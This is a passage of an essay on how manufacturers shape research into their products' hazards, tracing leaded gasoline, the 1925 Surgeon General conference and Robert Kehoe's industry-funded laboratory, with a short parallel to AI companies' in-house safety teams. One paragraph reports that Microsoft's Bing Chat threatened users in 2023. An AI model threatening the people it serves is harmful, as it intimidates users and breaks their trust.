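# Industry-controlled hazard research, from tetraethyl lead to in-house AI safety teams

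## How a manufacturer can control what is known about its product's hazards

For much of the twentieth century, the makers of leaded gasoline, several industrial chemicals and PFAS (a large family of persistent fluorinated chemicals) paid for much of the research into the hazards of their own products, housed some of it, and decided which results to release. The best-known case is Robert Kehoe's laboratory, where industry money supported the study of lead for forty years. Similarly, the companies that build the most capable AI models employ many of the people who study those models' dangers, and choose which outsiders may study them.

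So what happens to knowledge of a danger when the maker of the product controls the research on it?

A manufacturer can usually control what is known about its product's hazards without committing fraud. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) lists the ways technology companies shape what scientists find out about their products, including burying results, funding selectively and restricting data, and notes that these methods typically involve no fraud. A company can have at least five kinds of control over research, and can hold one without the others: paying for the work, choosing the question, owning the data, approving publication, and controlling the material that others would need to repeat the study.

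### The five powers

A sponsor, the company or trade body that pays for a study, can bias a field even if it never speaks to the scientists again. Researchers differ in their methods and hunches, and a company can give its grants to those whose methods already tend to produce reassuring results. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this industrial selection. The funded scientists publish more, win promotion and end up editing the journals, so the field shifts without anyone changing their mind. In heart medicine, drug companies backed researchers whose methods tended to find anti-arrhythmic drugs safe and effective, and many of those researchers became prominent with that funding. Industrial selection is one possible source of the funding effect, a statistical association between who pays for a study and what it concludes.

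A sponsor can also influence what is known by choosing the research question, even when the work it pays for is excellent. *Developing and evaluating an educational intervention on conflicts of interest* describes internal documents from 1959 to 1971 that show the sugar industry funding research into a vaccine against tooth decay and enzymes that break up plaque. These were reasonable things to study, but they drew attention away from eating less sugar. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a later count of projects sponsored by the food industry, which found that 40% were on lack of physical activity and 10% on highly processed food. The count can't establish what the funders intended, but it does show which questions their money was likely to answer.

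The best numbers on the next two powers come from drug trials rather than toxicology, because ethics committees keep the trial protocols on file and outsiders can count what the contracts allow. Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021), in *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, used freedom-of-information requests to obtain the documents of 42 trials with industry involvement that Danish committees had approved in 2012 and 2013. Companies fully sponsored 32 of these trials. The company owned the data in 19 of the 32, the documents left ownership unclear in 13, and the investigators owned the data in none. A scientist who doesn't own the data can analyse what the company gives her, but she may have no right to share it with a colleague who doubts her findings.

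A publication veto is a sponsor's right to stop or delay the release of results. How common it is depends heavily on what one counts. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) examined 456 protocols from 2000 to 2003 that mentioned a publication agreement. In 393 of them (86%), the industry partner could disapprove a manuscript or at least review it. The researchers combined these rights only because the contracts were so ambiguous, but reviewing a draft is a much weaker right than blocking it, so 86% is not the share of protocols with a veto. The smaller Danish sample is more useful here because it separates the rights. Sponsors could review manuscripts in 30 of the 42 trials, delay publication in 21, and make comments that the investigators had to obey in 13. A fair guess is that sponsors had a veto in half of those trials.

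Readers of the resulting articles would seldom know about restrictions on publication. Kasenda and colleagues found 25 articles whose authors suggested they had been free to publish as they liked, but in 18 of those cases the protocol contained a restriction.

Unlike the other methods, controlling access to the material restricts even scientists who never took the company's money. Buyers of genetically modified seed must sign a user agreement. According to Scientific American's 2009 editorial *Do Seed Companies Control GM Crop Research?*, agreements from companies such as Monsanto, Pioneer and Syngenta had forbidden any independent research on the seeds for a decade. Without permission, a scientist could not compare two companies' seeds or look for environmental side effects. The editorial is advocacy, but 24 specialists in corn insects had made the same complaint to the US Environmental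 Protection Agency (EPA), most of them anonymously because they still needed seeds. By May 2010 the companies had made some concessions, according to Resilience's *Companies put restrictions on research into GM crops* (2010), though researchers still found them reluctant.

### One invented study

Following a single hypothetical study from start to finish makes it easier to see how these powers work. A company sells a floor sealant, and some of the workers who spray it complain of breathlessness. The company hires an honest and competent epidemiologist. Without exposure to the sealant, one worker in a hundred would develop a certain lung disease over ten years. The sealant doubles that risk to two in a hundred, but nobody knows this yet.

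Suppose a researcher wants to study whether workers who spray a manufacturer's sealant get more lung disease. The manufacturer would rather pay for a study of whether masks reduce the amount of sealant they inhale. Masks probably do, and the finding would be true and useful, but it wouldn't show whether the workers get more lung disease.

The budget covers 100 sprayers. If the sealant were harmless, the researcher should expect one case among them. It doubles the risk, so she should expect two. In a sample this small, though, there is a 40% chance that she sees one case or none, which would make the sealant look harmless. With 1,000 sprayers, the chance of seeing no more than the ten cases expected with a harmless product falls to about 1%. The sponsor can therefore change the odds of a clean result by choosing the sample size, without interfering in the research itself.

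Design also includes the choice of comparison. If she compares the sprayers with packers who breathe the same air in the next room, part of the difference disappears. Drug companies have a similar choice. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials tested the company's drug against a placebo, another of its own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. Few of the industry-funded trials could have shown that a rival's product was better.

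A manufacturer can influence which workers a researcher studies because it owns the personnel records. If it gives her a list of only current employees, the list will omit anyone who left because of poor health, such as a man who quit last year because he couldn't climb the stairs. The study may then underestimate the product's harm, even if every record she receives is accurate.

Subtler choices, such as when to measure and which statistical rule to use, can also affect what a company's research finds. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that when Twitter tested whether crowd-sourced notes slow the spread of misinformation, its researchers measured sharing only after a note had appeared, when most of the sharing had already happened. They also compare the statistical rules in different studies of Facebook. Researchers at Meta, Facebook's parent company, counted benefits to well-being at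 a lenient threshold (p < 0.1, where p is the chance of a result at least that large if there were no real effect). A collaboration on the 2020 US election corrected for the number of comparisons it made. This raised the p-value for a 2.6% drop in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform from 0.015 to 0.076, so the drop counted as no effect. The same result can therefore count as a finding or not, depending on the rule researchers choose. The difference between these studies isn't proof of bad faith, since correcting for many comparisons is good practice and different teams did the two pieces of work.

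At the sealant company, three of the hundred sprayers fall ill and the epidemiologist drafts a report. Her contract lets the company delay it. During the delay, the company commissions two more studies of the same size at other plants. The chance that at least one of them shows no excess illness is about 64%. If one does, the company can publish it promptly and call the first result preliminary, which is defensible for a study of 100 workers.

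The public sees a brochure mentioning a peer-reviewed study that found no sign of harm. An outside scientist who wants to check that finding needs the formula, the exposure records and the names of former employees. The company calls the formula a trade secret. *Commons Ignorance* (Wagner, 2004) explains that under US environmental law, such a claim can keep information from doctors and exposed members of the public until an agency reviews and rejects it.

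*The Science for Profit Model* (Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2021) reviewed 68 works on corporate influence over science and found that companies in eight sectors, from tobacco to gambling, used the same broad strategies, which it broke down into 64 specific tactics. Because the review covered only literature about industry influence, it documents what companies have done but can't be used to estimate how often a typical company does it.

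### Three ways to end up not knowing

The public can remain ignorant of a hazard because nobody studies it, because somebody studies it badly, or because somebody studies it well and the company keeps the results private. These cases look much the same from outside, but they leave different evidence and need different remedies.

Wendy Wagner, an American law professor, has made the fullest case that not studying a product's hazards can be a deliberate choice. *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner 1997) bases this argument on liability law. Someone who falls ill decades after exposure has to prove that the product caused the illness, which takes toxicity research. The manufacturer is best placed to do that research. If it does none, usually nobody else does either, and the lawsuit fails. If it does the research and finds a problem, it has produced the plaintiff's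 best evidence. When Wagner wrote, more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce had no toxicity research.

That figure is now old, and companies did not necessarily cause every gap in it. Wagner separates preventable ignorance from questions that no practical experiment can settle. A laboratory would need about six million rodents, for example, to show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million. But some ignorance was clearly preventable. In 1980 the US Centers for Disease Control asked tampon makers for safety research on toxic shock syndrome and received almost nothing. The agency's own second study isolated the cause within about a month.

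Critics can challenge the methods of a bad study once it is published, but if a company withholds a good study, they have nothing to examine until a lawsuit or leak reveals it. A.H. Robins, the maker of the Dalkon Shield contraceptive device, both avoided research and hid it. The company tested the device very little before selling it, then ran a two-year study on baboons in which some suffered a perforated uterus, and never gave the results to the medical profession.

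The remedies can conflict. A law that makes companies disclose what they know is meant to stop them from hiding findings, but it also gives them a reason to know less. Wagner makes this criticism of the US Toxic Substances Control Act, which generally requires manufacturers to provide only the safety information they already have.

A lack of research doesn't show that a product is dangerous. Merrell Dow did little safety testing on Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, and lost early lawsuits partly for that reason. Later evidence suggested that the drug caused birth defects extremely rarely, if ever.

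### Why companies do hazard research anyway

Companies have investigated their products' hazards, and left files for historians to read, partly because staying ignorant can cost them more. Workers are exposed to the product first and at the highest doses. When they fall ill, the company has to find out why to keep the plant running, whether or not its managers care about their welfare. Routine quality control also turns up hazards, since a chemist testing for contaminants may find a toxic one.

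The law sometimes leads manufacturers to research their products' hazards. Makers of new pesticides must run specified toxicity tests before they can sell them. Liability can encourage research as well as discourage it. Research on Bendectin and on breast implants peaked after juries had found against the manufacturers, when favorable results had become worth funding. Wagner gives another example from cancer regulation. The EPA usually assumes that even the smallest dose of a carcinogen carries some risk, so new research can hardly make a company's position worse, and industry has funded a good deal of work on how chemicals cause cancer. On this account, what a company investigates depends largely on what regulators and courts assume while the answer is unknown. Wagner acknowledges that managers do not always follow their financial interest, so this can't be the whole explanation.

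Finally, the company knows things about its product that outsiders do not, including what is in it, what contaminates it, where the waste goes and which employees have developed rashes. An outside laboratory would need years to reconstruct some of this and could never get the rest. Barring manufacturers from studying their own products would therefore eliminate much of the best evidence. The main difficulty is getting that evidence out of the company in a form that others can trust.

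AI developers are in much the same position. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have in-house safety teams that study the dangers of those models. These teams can see things that outsiders mostly cannot. Model access, meaning what a researcher may use or see of a model, ranges from typing questions into a public chatbot to working with the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), training records and unreleased versions.

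The public can use a chatbot directly, which is more access than most people ever had to an industrial chemical, and this can expose a problem quickly. In February 2023 users of Microsoft's Bing Chat found that it sometimes threatened them. Explaining the behaviour was harder. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) recounts that Microsoft patched the problem but published no report on the technical and institutional choices behind it.

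## Leaded gasoline, 1921 to 1926: worker deaths, company-paid tests and a federal inquiry

In 1923 General Motors began selling gasoline that contained tetraethyl lead (TEL), a liquid lead compound that prevents engine knock. A car engine's pistons compress a mixture of gasoline and air, which a spark then ignites. Compressing the mixture more gets more work out of each gallon, but past a certain point the fuel burns far too fast. This is knock, which makes a hammering sound that worries drivers, and it can damage the engine. Charles Kettering, the company's head of research, told a federal conference that cars were using only about 5% of the energy in their gasoline, and that engines with higher compression could improve on that by at least half. The U.S. Public Health Service printed his speech in its *Proceedings of a Conference to Determine Whether or Not There Is a Public Health Question*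 (1925).

Kettering's researchers spent years looking for something to add to the fuel. Iodine worked at about 3% of the mixture and aniline at 2%, but nobody could supply enough of either. Tetraethyl lead (TEL) worked at about one-thirteenth of 1%. Kovarik (2005), in *Ethyl*, dates the discovery to 9 December 1921 and puts the cost at about a cent per gallon of gasoline. Thomas Midgley, who led the fuel work, calculated in 1923 that TEL could bring in about $36 million a year.

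Drivers in Dayton, Ohio, could buy the new fuel from 1 February 1923. Its trade name, Ethyl, left out the word "lead". In August 1924 General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation to market it. DuPont, a part-owner of General Motors, made most of the TEL.

### Tests that the manufacturer paid for

Physicians had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and some scientists objected before leaded gasoline went on sale. In October 1922 William Mansfield Clark, a chemistry professor, warned the Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health". TEL had already poisoned several people who made it, and he expected lead dust from exhausts to hang low over busy roads. According to *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985), one senior official wanted the Service to run experiments. The director of the division that would have run them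 refused, arguing that they might take a year and that ordinary use would show whether there was a risk. He suggested getting the data from industry instead. But when the Surgeon General asked DuPont's chairman about the effects on public health, Midgley answered that nobody had collected any experimental data, though he was confident that the average street would contain too little lead to detect.

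The US Public Health Service had no money for a study, as Surgeon General Hugh Cumming later explained. General Motors had the money, but its managers expected the public to distrust a purely private study. The company asked Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist and an authority on exhaust gases, to investigate tetraethyl lead, but he declined because the terms would have given him too little freedom. General Motors reached an agreement with the US Bureau of Mines, which had a research station in Pittsburgh. The company would pay for the tests, and the Bureau would provide the laboratory and the government's name.

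The terms became stricter over the following year, as Rosner and Markowitz show from the Bureau's correspondence. The contract of September 1923 left the Bureau fairly free to report its final conclusions, though Kettering asked it not to issue press or progress reports because he feared scare headlines. In June 1924 General Motors added a clause requiring the Bureau to submit every manuscript for "comment and criticism" before publication. Two months later Ethyl asked for the right of "approval" as well, and the Bureau agreed, which gave the company a veto over publication.

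The Bureau's staff also wrote "ethyl" instead of "lead" in their internal letters. The superintendent in Pittsburgh explained that news sometimes leaked to the newspapers, and that the word "lead" might prejudice people against the fuel. The companies, however, talked publicly about results that looked good. In July 1924, months before the Bureau published anything, the industry research director Graham Edgar told the American Medical Association that the tests would show no danger of lead poisoning from exhaust.

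The Bureau's researchers exposed monkeys, dogs, rabbits and guinea pigs to the exhaust of an engine running on leaded gasoline. By the summer of 1924, after about nine months of tests, they had seen no symptoms of poisoning. The Public Health Service summarised the results in *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926). Exhaust from fuel with the commercial dose of TEL had no effect on the animals when carbon monoxide stayed below 0.02% of the air. However, prolonged exposure to air containing 0.3% of unburned leaded gasoline vapour caused lead to build up in their bodies.

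The researchers diluted the exhaust to keep carbon monoxide from poisoning the animals, but this also diluted the lead. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard physician and one of the country's leading authorities on lead poisoning, noticed that the Bureau had also kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust accumulate, which was the hazard Clark had worried about. The experiment could therefore show little about the danger on a street after years of traffic.

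### Deaths at three plants

Undiluted TEL is much more dangerous than gasoline that contains traces of it. TEL enters the body through the skin as well as the lungs, and its early symptoms differ from those of ordinary lead poisoning. The first plant managers watched for the ordinary symptoms. Workers exposed to TEL lost sleep, hallucinated and sometimes became violent. At DuPont's plant in Deepwater, New Jersey, so many men snatched at imaginary insects that their colleagues called the plant the House of the Butterflies.

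Two men died at the General Motors plant in Dayton in the spring of 1924. The company then hired Robert Kehoe, a young physiologist at the University of Cincinnati, to examine the workers and find ways to make the plant safer. The worst episode came at Standard Oil's new plant at Bayway, New Jersey. Between 26 and 30 October, five of its 49 workers died and 35 others suffered tremors, hallucinations and other serious symptoms. DuPont engineers had visited the plant in September and found the precautions "grossly inadequate", according to a confidential company report that Kovarik quotes.

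The number of deaths is not settled. In *The House That Robert A. Kehoe Built* (1966), a history from inside Kehoe's laboratory, Campbell counts eleven up to February 1925, based partly on figures Hamilton published that year. Kovarik's total is at least 19.

| Plant and operator | Deaths, Campbell | Deaths, Kovarik | Reported poisonings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dayton, General Motors | 2 | at least 2 | about 60 (Kehoe, 1925) |
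| Deepwater, DuPont | 4 | 10 | over 300 (*New York Times*) |
| Bayway, Standard Oil | 5 | 7 | 35 (Rosner and Markowitz) |

The companies' control over information is one reason to be wary of the lower figures. Frank Durr had worked for DuPont since he was 12, and TEL killed him at 37. His local newspaper printed nothing about his death, and its editor told the *New York Times* that DuPont suppressed news about the lead plant. The company also had much control over the hospital that treated its workers. New Jersey's labor commissioner said that nobody had told him the Bayway men might be in danger.

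Midgley blamed the workers for ignoring instructions. At a press conference he washed his hands in what he presented as pure TEL and said he could do this every day without risk. About a year earlier he had taken a long holiday in Florida to recover from lead poisoning. New York City, Philadelphia and several other places banned the fuel despite his assurances.

The Bureau of Mines published its preliminary findings on 31 October 1924, the day after the fifth Bayway worker died. General Motors had told the government that it was time to release them. The Bureau judged the danger of lead building up in the streets "seemingly remote", and the *New York Times* reported that there was no peril to the public. Hubert Work, the cabinet secretary who had overseen the Bureau, admitted the following May that people had accepted the Bureau's statement as final when it was a progress report.

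Cecil Drinker, who edited the *Journal of Industrial Hygiene*, wrote to the Bureau that its report was inadequate for such an important problem. Hamilton told the Surgeon General that General Motors' money would always make workers doubt a reassuring result. The report's most useful defender was Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio Department of Health, whom other specialists regarded as independent although he was a paid consultant to Ethyl. Rosner and Markowitz found that he wrote an unsigned editorial for the *American Journal of Public Health* supporting the fuel's "complete safety". He also advised the Workers' Health Bureau, a labour group that opposed leaded gasoline, and secretly passed its criticisms to the government so officials could prepare a reply.

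### The conference of 20 May 1925

Cumming responded to the public alarm by calling a national conference in Washington. Ethyl stopped distributing TEL on 5 May, about two weeks before the conference met. More than 100 people came from industry, labour, universities and health departments. Cumming opened by telling them that no federal law would let his Service restrict interstate shipments of TEL, even if they decided it was harmful.

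The companies conceded that manufacturing TEL had killed people and argued that they had fixed the problem. DuPont's general manager said the firm had redesigned its newest plant after fatalities there, and that no worker had shown symptoms since it reopened in March. Kehoe presented a study of 30 men in Dayton who had handled leaded gasoline or worked around its exhaust, most of them for at least two years. He found no signs of lead poisoning. The men he had tested so far had lead in their urine and faeces but, to his surprise, so did men who had never worked with the fuel.

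Henderson and Hamilton were more worried about people outside the plants. In a speech that April, Henderson had predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly every car would be using the fuel before the public noticed. He told the conference that 999 out of 1,000 ordinary physicians would probably fail to recognise a mild case in someone who had inhaled TEL, as Mielke (2018) recounts in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*. Hamilton asked, "How are you going to control the whole country?" She did not think that the precautions of a well-run factory could work on the streets.

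Frank Howard of Standard Oil, who spoke for Ethyl, answered that health could not be considered alone. He said that civilisation depended on motor fuel, and he called TEL, which had come after a decade of research, an "apparent gift of God". He asked whether the industry should give it up because some animals had died in some experiments, and argued that fear without proof did not justify stopping.

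His argument was strongest if nothing else could prevent knock, but Kovarik shows that the companies knew of alternatives. Gasoline containing 10 to 20% ethyl alcohol resisted knock about as well as leaded fuel, and Midgley had discussed both alcohol and benzol, a coal-tar product, in a 1922 paper. A few months after the conference, Howard himself wrote to Kettering that benzol blends prevented knock as well as Ethyl or better. It's less clear that refiners could have made enough of either for the whole country at a price close to a cent a gallon, and Kettering told the conference that such methods would not work for the great bulk of American gasoline. The delegates never examined the question. According to the *New York World*, the organisers had planned to hear from people with rival additives but dropped them at the last minute.

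### Who had to prove what

Historians remember the conference for Kehoe's offer, on the company's behalf, to stop distributing leaded gasoline immediately if anyone could show that "an actual hazard exists" in handling it or breathing its exhaust. But he argued that so useful a material should not be discarded on the basis of opinion. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, treats this as the origin of the Kehoe paradigm, the rule that a product stays in use until critics prove actual harm.

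Kehoe's promise left Ethyl with most of the advantages, though it sounded like a concession. He did not define what counted as an actual hazard or name anyone other than the company to decide whether critics had shown one. No one could have enforced the promise in law. The critics had to supply the evidence, but most of the data at the conference came from the companies or from tests they had paid the Bureau to run.

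The biggest problem with the proof Kehoe wanted was how long it would take. Lead accumulates in the body, so the proof could come only from people who had already been breathing exhaust for years. Nriagu draws on the historian Alan Loeb, who pointed out that Ethyl did well either way. The company would be vindicated if the fuel proved harmless, and even if it proved harmful, Ethyl would have sold it until the proof came, while the public bore the damage.

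M. DeM. Touart, the medical director of a New York hospital, had treated 39 of the Bayway victims. He said that leaded gasoline was under suspicion and that the companies should withhold it until somebody had conclusively shown that it was not poisonous. Henderson took the same view in a letter to the Bureau of Mines.

Taken literally, Touart's rule is impossible for any experiment to satisfy, since a larger or longer study might always find harm that a smaller one missed. Hayhurst privately raised a related objection. He agreed that lead did not belong in the human body, but thought the same reasoning would rule out gasoline itself and a thousand other hazards of modern life. Most of the public health officials at the conference also wanted strong evidence of harm before a ban. Henry Vaughan, the president of the American Public Health Association, said that health statistics from large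 cities did not justify one, and Hayhurst argued that 27 months of sales should already have produced some poisonings.

That last argument is weak if Henderson was right about doctors. Physicians don't report a disease they can't recognise, so a lack of reported cases wouldn't have shown that the fuel was safe. A middle course between the two rules was to keep the fuel off the market for a fixed time while people with no stake in it studied it properly.

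The conference asked the Surgeon General to appoint seven experts, who would report by 1 January 1926 if possible, and resolved that the government should pay for their investigation "exclusively out of public funds". It also endorsed Ethyl's temporary suspension of sales, which Nriagu regards as a masterful exercise in public relations. Hamilton was pleased with the conference, which she thought had taken the decision away from industry and given it to university scientists.

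### The committee's study

The seven members came from the medical and public health establishment, and William Howell, a physiologist at Johns Hopkins, chaired the group. James Leake, a Public Health Service surgeon, ran the investigation. He had only about six months, so he looked for people who had already been using leaded gasoline rather than expose new subjects. He found them in southwestern Ohio, where the fuel had first gone on general sale and drivers were still using it.

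Leake's team examined 252 men in five groups:

- 36 city employees in Dayton who drove cars on ordinary gasoline;
- 77 employees of a Dayton utility company whose cars had used only leaded gasoline since July 1923;
- 21 garage workers and fuel handlers who worked with ordinary gasoline;
- 57 garage workers and fuel handlers who worked with leaded gasoline;
- 61 men in industrial plants with a known hazard from lead dust.

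The dust-exposed men were included to test the method, because a clean result among the drivers would mean little if the doctors could not detect lead in the dust-exposed men. The team measured lead in the men's faeces, tested the strength of their wrists and fingers, and looked for stippled (speckled) red blood cells, which can be an early sign of lead absorption. They also sampled the air and dust in garages. Kovarik reports that they found some stippling but no outward signs of lead poisoning. The committee noted a slight storage of lead. It concluded that there were "at present no good grounds" for prohibiting leaded gasoline, provided that proper regulations controlled its distribution and use.

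This study was much better than the Bureau's for judging the risk to people. It used human subjects in ordinary conditions, had a comparison group, and included a check on its sensitivity. But it was small and short, and because all the subjects were adult men, it could not show what the fuel would do to children. None of the utility's drivers had used the fuel in their work cars for much more than two years. If leaded gasoline had made one exposed man in a thousand seriously ill in that time, there would have been about an 87% chance of seeing no such case among the 134 who used or handled it.

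Although publicly funded, the committee also relied on Ethyl's data to estimate how much lead would reach the public. A test from the company's laboratory suggested that 70% of the lead stayed inside the engine. Reid Hunt, a Harvard pharmacologist on the committee, very tentatively estimated 0.02 micrograms of lead per cubic metre of air. Kovarik objects that an engine can't keep storing lead for its whole life, and that the test engine had run for only 1,000 hours. Independent researchers who measured city air in the 1960s found far more lead than Hunt had estimated.

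The committee members knew their study was limited and warned that conditions might become very different if the fuel came into widespread use. Even the slight storage of lead they had seen, they cautioned, might eventually cause recognisable poisoning, or less obvious chronic disease, in susceptible people. They wrote that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress for money to continue it under his supervision. One of them, Charles-Edward Winslow of Yale, also wanted an intensive search for additives that contained less poisonous metals or no metal.

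A second public conference, which Hamilton attended, adopted the report unanimously on 19 January 1926. It also resolved that the Public Health Service should have the funds to investigate industrial hazards thoroughly. The Service drafted safety regulations for the states to adopt voluntarily, and Ethyl returned to the market.

The Public Health Service did not fund the committee's plan for further research, and nobody carried it out. The Service instead accepted an argument that Kehoe later set out in writing. Since the committee had found no immediate danger to the public, he wrote, such extensive studies should not continue at public expense "but at the expense of the industry most concerned", with the Service supervising. Ethyl and the scientists it employed did the later studies, with Kehoe in charge. Campbell wrote in her 1966 history of his laboratory that the committee itself had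 recommended further investigations at the industry's expense, although it had actually asked for an appropriation from Congress.

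## Robert Kehoe's laboratory and the claim of a safe level of lead, 1926 to 1966

For forty years after leaded gasoline returned to the market in 1926, most of what Americans learned about lead in the human body came from Robert Kehoe's laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. The companies that made and sold the fuel paid for most of the laboratory's research on lead. Kehoe concluded that lead is a normal part of the body, that people excrete about as much as they take in, and that it does no harm below a certain level in the blood. His measurements did not fully support these conclusions, because the people he used as a baseline were absorbing lead from other sources. Clair Patterson, a geochemist with no medical training, was the first to challenge him effectively, in 1965.

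### One man, several employers

Late in 1925 Kehoe moved his research from Dayton into a few rooms at the university's medical college. Ethyl, DuPont and the refrigerator maker Frigidaire then gave the university $130,000 to build and equip a laboratory, according to Campbell. It opened in December 1930 and was named after Charles Kettering of General Motors.

Kehoe directed the Kettering Laboratory and became a professor of industrial medicine. He was also Ethyl's medical director and a consultant to DuPont. Nriagu reports that the university paid him a dollar a year and the lead industry paid the rest of his salary. He could probably have earned more elsewhere. William Ashe, who had helped him set up the laboratory's training programme, wrote in a 1966 profile that Ethyl had wanted Kehoe full-time, but Kehoe refused to leave academic medicine.

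In April 1947 Kehoe wrote to Ethyl's executives asking for help paying for a larger building. According to the accounts in his memorandum, *The Extension of the Facilities of the Kettering Laboratory* (Kehoe, 1947), the laboratory had spent about $1.4 million on experiments since 1925, and Ethyl had paid roughly three-quarters of that. But by 1946 Ethyl's work made up only 52% of the spending. The sponsors now included Monsanto, Dow and the American Petroleum Institute, the oil companies' trade body.

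Kehoe knew that his two main jobs could conflict. Partway through the memorandum he wrote that he would have to set aside his concerns as a member of the faculty and consider his responsibilities to Ethyl, whether or not this could be done. As Ethyl's medical director, he requested the company's investigations from the laboratory, which he also directed. Ethyl's medical department had its offices in the laboratory too. He had considered moving it out, but decided that any serious criticism would come from malice and be unavoidable anyway.

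The laboratory did routine work for Ethyl as well as research. Its chemists measured lead in the blood, urine and faeces of workers at the company's plants, and in samples from people who claimed that leaded gasoline had injured them. So the scientists working out how much lead was safe also supplied the measurements when somebody complained about the product.

Few others were doing this research. Kehoe told the university's president that his laboratory was "the only source of new information" on safe levels of lead. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, estimates that industry provided nearly all the money for lead research for about fifty years, and that most of it went to Kehoe. This was partly because the government had largely withdrawn after 1926. The Bureau of Mines lost the right to accept industry money for research in the early 1930s, and by 1947 the Public Health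 Service had narrowed its industrial hygiene work.

Kehoe wrote to Ethyl's executives that if lead in the air was dangerous to the public, "we shall be the first to know it", and Ethyl would hear all about it. Health authorities would have to come to the laboratory for information. He thought this could matter a great deal when somebody proposed "misguided measures which might do serious harm to the industry". He was offering Ethyl advance notice of any danger and a trusted source of information that it had paid for. He was not offering to hide a hazard, since he also wrote that reasonable evidence of danger to the public would require further safeguards.

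### Who decided what to publish

Campbell, who joined Kehoe's staff in the 1940s, wrote that the laboratory's agreements protected the university's academic rights and let the laboratory's staff decide what to publish. She compared a sponsor to a doctor's patient. By July 1965 the staff had produced 635 publications and sent about 700 reports to sponsors. These totals can't show how much stayed private, because one report might lead to several articles and another to none.

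In Ashe's more detailed account of the policy, Kehoe accepted that companies were entitled to some secrets, but felt obliged to publish when his work revealed a serious hazard to workers or customers. He argued with corporate lawyers about this and nearly always won. Some sponsors took their research back into their own laboratories, but unions and many courts regarded the results as biased in the company's favour. They did not see Cincinnati's results that way, and Kehoe sometimes repeated a company's study to confirm that it had been right. Sponsors were therefore paying partly for the university's name, which would have lost its value if they had openly controlled what the laboratory published.

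Kenneth Bridbord and David Hanson, who drafted the first federal health limits on lead in gasoline in the early 1970s, describe the industry's influence very differently. In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (2009), they write that the lead industry could impede the flow of information about leaded gasoline, partly through rules requiring scientists to get approval before publishing. They were describing the whole field rather than Kehoe's contracts in particular, and they entered it after he had retired. Ashe and Campbell were closer to the laboratory but wrote to honour Kehoe.

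Both accounts could be true, because Ethyl would not have needed a veto over publication if it could rely on Kehoe's judgement. Ashe recalled that no report left the building until Kehoe had studied it himself, however much the sponsors complained about the delay. Even if every contract left publication to the laboratory, Kehoe, who was also Ethyl's medical director, made the final decision on publishing research on lead.

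A 1953 letter shows how closely Ethyl worked with Kehoe. A refinery had asked Ethyl for the maximum amount of TEL it could use in gasoline. Fleck (1953), writing from Ethyl's New York office to Kehoe's university address, asked for his comments so that the company's answer would be "consistent with your views". Fleck was deferring to Kehoe as a scientist rather than telling him what to think, but Kehoe was also helping Ethyl answer its customers.

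The lead trade also circulated Kehoe's conclusions. In one mailing, it enclosed his article *Antiknock Compounds and Public Health* and wrote in the heading that medical studies showed lead in gasoline and exhaust created "no hazards". The byline identified him as director of a university laboratory.

### Protecting the people who handled the fuel

The strongest defence of Kehoe is what he did for workers. Before 1926 Ethyl sold concentrated TEL in small cans to service stations, where attendants mixed it into the gasoline. On Kehoe's advice, Ethyl then sold the concentrate only to refineries. This greatly reduced the number of people who handled it, and the company could train and supervise those who did. In *Tetraethyl Lead*, written in or after 1959, Kehoe estimated that continuing to supply service stations would have put hundreds of thousands of attendants at risk.

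The rules were part of the sales contract. A refinery had to build its mixing equipment to Ethyl's design and let the company's engineers and doctors supervise the work. The doctors decided who was fit for the job and examined the workers regularly. Kehoe claimed that no worker at a mixing plant in the United States or Canada had ever suffered TEL poisoning under these rules. He believed the same was true in other countries that had followed the rules consistently, though he admitted he didn't have the documents to prove it.

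Kehoe also acknowledged some failures. He wrote that the industry should have studied TEL's toxicity before selling it, and had not done so in time to prevent "all serious trouble". A few years after 1926, men who went inside large storage tanks to clean them faced a new danger. Kehoe's staff worked out precautions, but some contractors and military crews did not know about them, and there were serious casualties. This is Kehoe's account of his own programme, so it needs some caution. Still, it's hard to see why he would have invented the casualties, and moving a deadly liquid out of ordinary service stations must have prevented many injuries.

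The laboratory also investigated dangerous refrigerants, after gases leaking from household refrigerators had killed people. It trained 125 doctors, engineers and other specialists between 1950 and the mid-1960s. Of the 86 doctors, 38 went to work in industry and 27 in government. Kehoe served as president of the main professional societies for industrial hygiene and occupational medicine. Suskind (1990) called the laboratory "a pioneer in lead research" in *Kettering Laboratory*, a letter to the *American Journal of Public Health*.

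The success with workers did not show that the fuel was safe for the public. Kehoe protected workers by limiting who touched the concentrate, watching them closely and moving them away from danger, but nobody could do this for everyone who breathed exhaust. The public would be safe only if the amount of lead reaching them was harmless in itself, and Kehoe set out to establish that it was.

### From normal to safe

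Kehoe's argument began with his surprising finding in Dayton that men who had never worked with leaded fuel also had lead in their bodies. He treated these men as unexposed and concluded that some lead in the body was normal.

That conclusion holds only if the men had no unusual contact with lead. But they worked at the same plant as the men who handled TEL, so they could have absorbed some without touching it. When critics pointed this out, Kehoe looked for people who lived far from any such factory.

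Kehoe went to a farming village outside Mexico City, where he measured lead in the soil, water, food and tableware, and took samples of the villagers' blood, urine and faeces. The villagers had lead in their bodies too, and he treated this as proof that lead was a natural part of human beings.

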